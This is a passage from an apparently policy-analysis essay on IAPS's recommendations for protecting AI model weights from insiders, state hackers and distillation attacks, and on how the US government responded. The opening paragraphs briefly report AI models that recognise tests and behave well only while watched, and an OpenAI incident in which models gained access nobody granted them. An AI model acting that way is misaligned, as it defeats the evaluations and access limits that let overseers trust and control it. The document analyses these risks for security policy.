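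Vetting carries over less well to AI models, because a new model has no employment record or references to check, only its training and testing. However, a developer can put a model through thousands of staged situations that tempt it to misbehave and can examine its internal workings, which an employer can't do with staff. The test results are hard to trust, because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. IAPS's report on decoys covers a related way to catch misbehaving agents.

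Human insiders and AI systems also differ in their motives. Delaney and colleagues listed grievances, ideology and work for a foreign state as reasons people turn against an employer. OpenAI's models were trying to get a high score, so a search for signs of disloyalty might have found nothing. The threat of prison may deter an employee but has no obvious equivalent for a model. AI systems may also act at a larger scale than a person. A company may run many copies of one model, all with the same flaw, and the attack on Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of automated actions.

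The OpenAI incident only partly supports the comparison between AI models and insiders, because the company had confined the models and never gave them an employee's access. The incident does show that a model can gain access nobody gave it, and a model that starts with broad access would have fewer barriers to overcome.

### How little IAPS has published on human insiders

IAPS has published much more about the dangers posed by AI models than by employees. Its main work on human insiders takes up about three pages of the April 2026 report, which list what to disclose rather than what to do. On vetting, for example, Delaney and colleagues asked for a summary of background checks for high-risk jobs, but did not discuss what the checks should cover, how often to repeat them or whether some staff should hold government security clearances. They called foreign agents a formidable risk and hard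 to catch, but did not explain how a company could screen for them without shutting out honest foreign researchers.

The report gives monitoring slightly more attention. Its indicators include whether the company logs every interaction with an internal model and looks for unusual patterns, and whether staff who think someone is targeting them can report it confidentially. Its only comment on privacy is that statistics about flagged staff should respect employment and privacy law. It does not discuss how much surveillance is justified or what protects an employee the company wrongly suspects.

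None of the posts that IAPS researchers published in their newsletter up to August 2026 is mainly about human insiders. Bearman's proposals to survey and support staff come closest, but Bearman suggested them to make stricter security easier to tolerate rather than to detect theft.

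## What IAPS asks of the US government, and what has been done

In March 2025, the Trump administration was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) set out what federal agencies could do to protect AI developers. IAPS argued that state hackers might become too capable for even the richest companies to handle alone, and that only governments have the intelligence and legal powers to counter them.

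### The March 2025 requests

IAPS wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write security standards for model weights equivalent to RAND's SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop states. NIST is a federal agency whose standards companies mostly follow by choice. RAND offered its lists only as guidance, so a developer has no agreed way to prove to a customer or insurer that it has reached a given level. With a NIST standard, customers and insurers could check a developer's security against it.

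Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich developed the idea in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, drawing on 21 experts. They found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres and proposed writing one in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to defences against states. Governments could then give the voluntary standard some force by making compliance a condition of federal contracts or exports.

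The US government also keeps a list of critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and communications, each with a lead agency. IAPS wanted the government to add a sector for AI and advanced computing, which would include AI developers, large cloud companies and chipmakers. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, coordinating federal help and offering technical assistance. Being on the list would not by itself require a company to improve its security.

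The other two requests would give developers information they can't collect themselves. One was for a pilot modelled on the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP). In CRISP, electricity companies share data about traffic on their networks with analysts, who compare it with classified intelligence and send back warnings. An AI developer in a similar scheme might learn that a server contacting its network belonged to a foreign spy agency. The second was for classified briefings on how states target the AI industry, so that developers could prepare before an attack.

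Grunewald and Brass Gershovich also wanted companies to share reports of breaches and near misses with governments. They noted that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of its 2023 breach, because it judged that the hacker was acting alone.

Later in 2025, IAPS advised the agency that runs US export controls to secure important models stored abroad. On its *Research and News* page, IAPS called weight theft a potential "compute shortcut" for adversaries who lack chips. Export controls proposed under President Biden would have required companies to secure models they stored or trained overseas. In The Cipher Brief, Covino and Delaney suggested that the Trump administration consider similar requirements, which would be more binding than most of what IAPS has asked for.

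### What changed after Mythos

A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, an IAPS memo of May 2026, made ten recommendations. Some continued the requests of the year before:

| Subject | March 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | NIST standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5 | Faster work on standards for high-security data centres, with no RAND level named |
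| Sector status | Critical infrastructure, led by Homeland Security | Not included |
| Threat detection | A pilot modelled on CRISP | Voluntary help from the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Threat intelligence | Classified briefings for developers | A central hub for AI risk information under the Director of National Intelligence |
| Testing | One federal contact for voluntary tests | Tests that include internal models |
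| Secure facilities | Classified test environments | A small pilot of secure inference |
| Federal expertise | A centre of excellence within NIST | At least $84 million a year for the centre that NIST now has |

That centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. Rosen and Covino wanted Congress to establish it in law as well as fund it. They also wanted it to negotiate access to internal models, because its existing agreements appeared to cover only models that companies meant to release. In May 2026, for example, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Such an agreement could miss a model that its developer planned to keep in-house.

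Inference means running a finished model. The proposed pilot would show whether advanced security is feasible in a small inference facility, and what it costs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published three months later, describes a design that divides a facility into strictly separate parts and uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. It concludes that proven technologies are enough to build such facilities now. This strengthens the case for a pilot, though running a model securely is easier than training one securely.

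Rosen and Covino did not explain why critical infrastructure status was no longer on the list. The memo also moved much of the work from Homeland Security to the intelligence agencies. The NSA would help developers detect attacks. The Director of National Intelligence's office would combine classified intelligence with what CAISI learned from companies and outside testers, then pass warnings to other agencies and to industry.

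### Distillation as a test case

The White House and Congress took up distillation attacks within three months. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese AI companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At roughly 700 exchanges per account, a single account might look like a busy customer. IAPS's March memo, *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), notes that one commercial proxy network, which resells access to models, was linked to 20,000 of the accounts. MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies, switched to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

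IAPS argued that companies could detect these campaigns but could not punish them. It made three proposals:

- **Export restrictions.** The government would consider adding the companies responsible to the Entity List. Exporters would then need a licence to sell them controlled goods, including advanced chips, and officials would normally refuse it.
- **Sanctions.** The government would assess whether the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act applies to distillation. Under the act, the President must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets that threatens US national security or economic stability.
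- **A defence framework.** NIST would explore minimum standards for controlling access and for detecting, preventing and responding to attacks. These would mainly help smaller model providers and cloud platforms that lack the expertise to defend themselves.

The second proposal has the weakest legal basis. IAPS acknowledged that treating capabilities extracted through distillation as a trade secret would be a new interpretation of the law.

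In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the Commerce Department identify attackers and publish a list of them. Officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the President could freeze their assets. A day after the committee met to consider the bill, the White House promised in a memorandum to share information with AI companies, develop best practices and explore ways to hold attackers accountable.

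IAPS welcomed both measures but wanted more. In a follow-up memo, its second titled *AI Distillation Attacks*, it criticised the White House for leaving out the link with chip exports, ignoring attackers' access to American chips through foreign cloud services, and not naming the legal powers it would use. IAPS also found four gaps in the bill. The bill did not address antitrust and privacy laws that may stop companies from cooperating, allow agencies to share what they learned across the government, bar federal agencies from using the attackers' models, or define the attacks as trade secret theft. To fix the last gap, IAPS proposed that the law deem listed attackers to have taken part in activity connected to such theft, which would settle by statute the question IAPS had called novel in March.

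*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argued against that approach. Someone who distils a model sees only the kind of answers any account holder can get, not its weights or source code, and it is hard to call those answers secret. A broad definition of theft could spread into private lawsuits and let leading developers, who trained their models on other people's work, stop others from learning from those models' behaviour. Legitimate developers also distil models. Elon Musk testified that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil one another's.

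Sokhansanj also doubted how much the Chinese companies had gained. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, but only 150,000 to DeepSeek, which makes some of China's most powerful models. IAPS had noted disagreement about how serious the threat was and called for a precautionary response.

Sokhansanj would instead use computer fraud laws against the fake accounts and proxy networks, and let companies share warnings without fear of antitrust suits. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supported tougher penalties than Sokhansanj did, but it also called for antitrust guidance and warned that screening customers would burden American cloud companies. Both sides therefore support information sharing, and the case for it does not depend on whether distillation is theft. The case for rewriting trade secret law is much weaker while nobody knows how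 much distillation contributes to Chinese models.

### What the government has done

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, overlapped with several of IAPS's requests. It called for standards for high-security data centres, a centre where companies could share information about AI threats, and cooperation with developers against hackers and insiders. But the standards were for data centres serving the military and intelligence agencies, and the plan gave tasks to the government rather than duties to companies. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the plan.

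The overlap does not show that IAPS influenced the plan. A bipartisan Senate working group, for example, already supported creating an information-sharing centre when Covino and Delaney recommended one.

Work on standards has been slow. Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), produced at NIST, is a draft analysis and not yet a standard. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains why existing rules fit AI data centers badly. Monitoring tools that work in an ordinary office network may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and shutting the cluster down to investigate a breach wastes costly computing time.

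AI had apparently not become a critical infrastructure sector by the summer of 2026. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called for making AI data centres the seventeenth sector, and in August the advocacy group ARI (2026) was still asking for AI as a whole to be designated.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they share it with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). This arrangement lets officials learn what a model can do and use it for defence,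 but does not require the developer to guard the model better.

In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien were mostly favourable, writing that the order advanced several recommendations from *After Mythos*. But O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider internal models that developers never intend to release. The 30-day period comes before a developer shares a model with outside partners, so a model that is never shared could fall outside the process. Bearman wanted the government to look beyond hacking to areas such as biological weapons and automated AI research, and to give outside evaluators a role. Bearman also warned that short access periods had already left some evaluators unable to reach firm conclusions.

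Three days later, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which came closer to what IAPS had requested on theft. He gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. Through the NSA's AI Security Center, the officials could share threat intelligence, test companies' defences, support research that companies could not do alone and strengthen data centres. They could also help vet staff, a subject on which IAPS has published little. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* that these partnerships are voluntary.

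The memorandum appeared about a month after *After Mythos*, and much of it matches the paper's recommendations. But the Action Plan had already called for this kind of cooperation, and IAPS was not the only group to propose it. RAND, for example, outlined a model in which companies regulate themselves while the government helps with standards, intelligence and expertise.

In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a safety accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. There is no penalty for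 missing the December deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The auditors are to monitor model safety, and whether they also examine protection against theft may depend on the January standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

So the order and the memorandum leave the protection of weights to developers, and the accord, as reported, sets no security level for them. The distillation bill would not change that, because it targets foreign attackers rather than American companies' defences. Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department but set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The government has found it easier to threaten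 foreign companies than to impose costs on American ones. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) still urged Washington to stop treating developers' security as a private business decision.

Two of the latest IAPS memos are broader in scope. *Priorities for Frontier AI Policy* calls for a comprehensive set of policies for the most powerful models throughout their life cycle. *Scaling Securely* recommends what the executive branch should do within six months to prepare for sudden jumps in capability that could outpace existing safeguards.

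### Objections to a larger government role

Much of the cost of strong security is the same for a small company as for a large one. If the government made an SL4 standard a condition of federal contracts, small developers might lose that business to the largest ones. The problem would be smaller if the standard applied only to the most dangerous models, since few small companies can afford to build them.

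Secrecy may also favour large companies. The administration did not publish the framework for early access that followed the June order. In August, Nolan (2026) reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. In September, ARI (2026) released a coalition letter asking Trump to make the framework public. The next month, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the framework as a de facto licensing system. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers. But that does not justify hiding which models the rules cover or how a company qualifies as a trusted partner.

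Another objection is that the same agencies write the tests and judge the results. A critique in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* warned that nobody outside the government could catch their errors, and proposed using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's newsletter that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". This objection applies more strongly to *After Mythos* than to IAPS's 2025 proposals, because the later memo relies more on the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. However, Rosen and Covino assigned model testing to CAISI, a civilian body, and wanted accredited outside auditors.

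The government may not keep secrets any better than the companies do. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich conceded that foreign states frequently breach even high-security government systems, and a government employee leaked access to xAI's internal models. Every official with access to an unreleased model is another person a spy could target. Threat briefings are less risky because they don't give officials access to a model. CAISI's tests of internal models would need security as strong as the developer's own.
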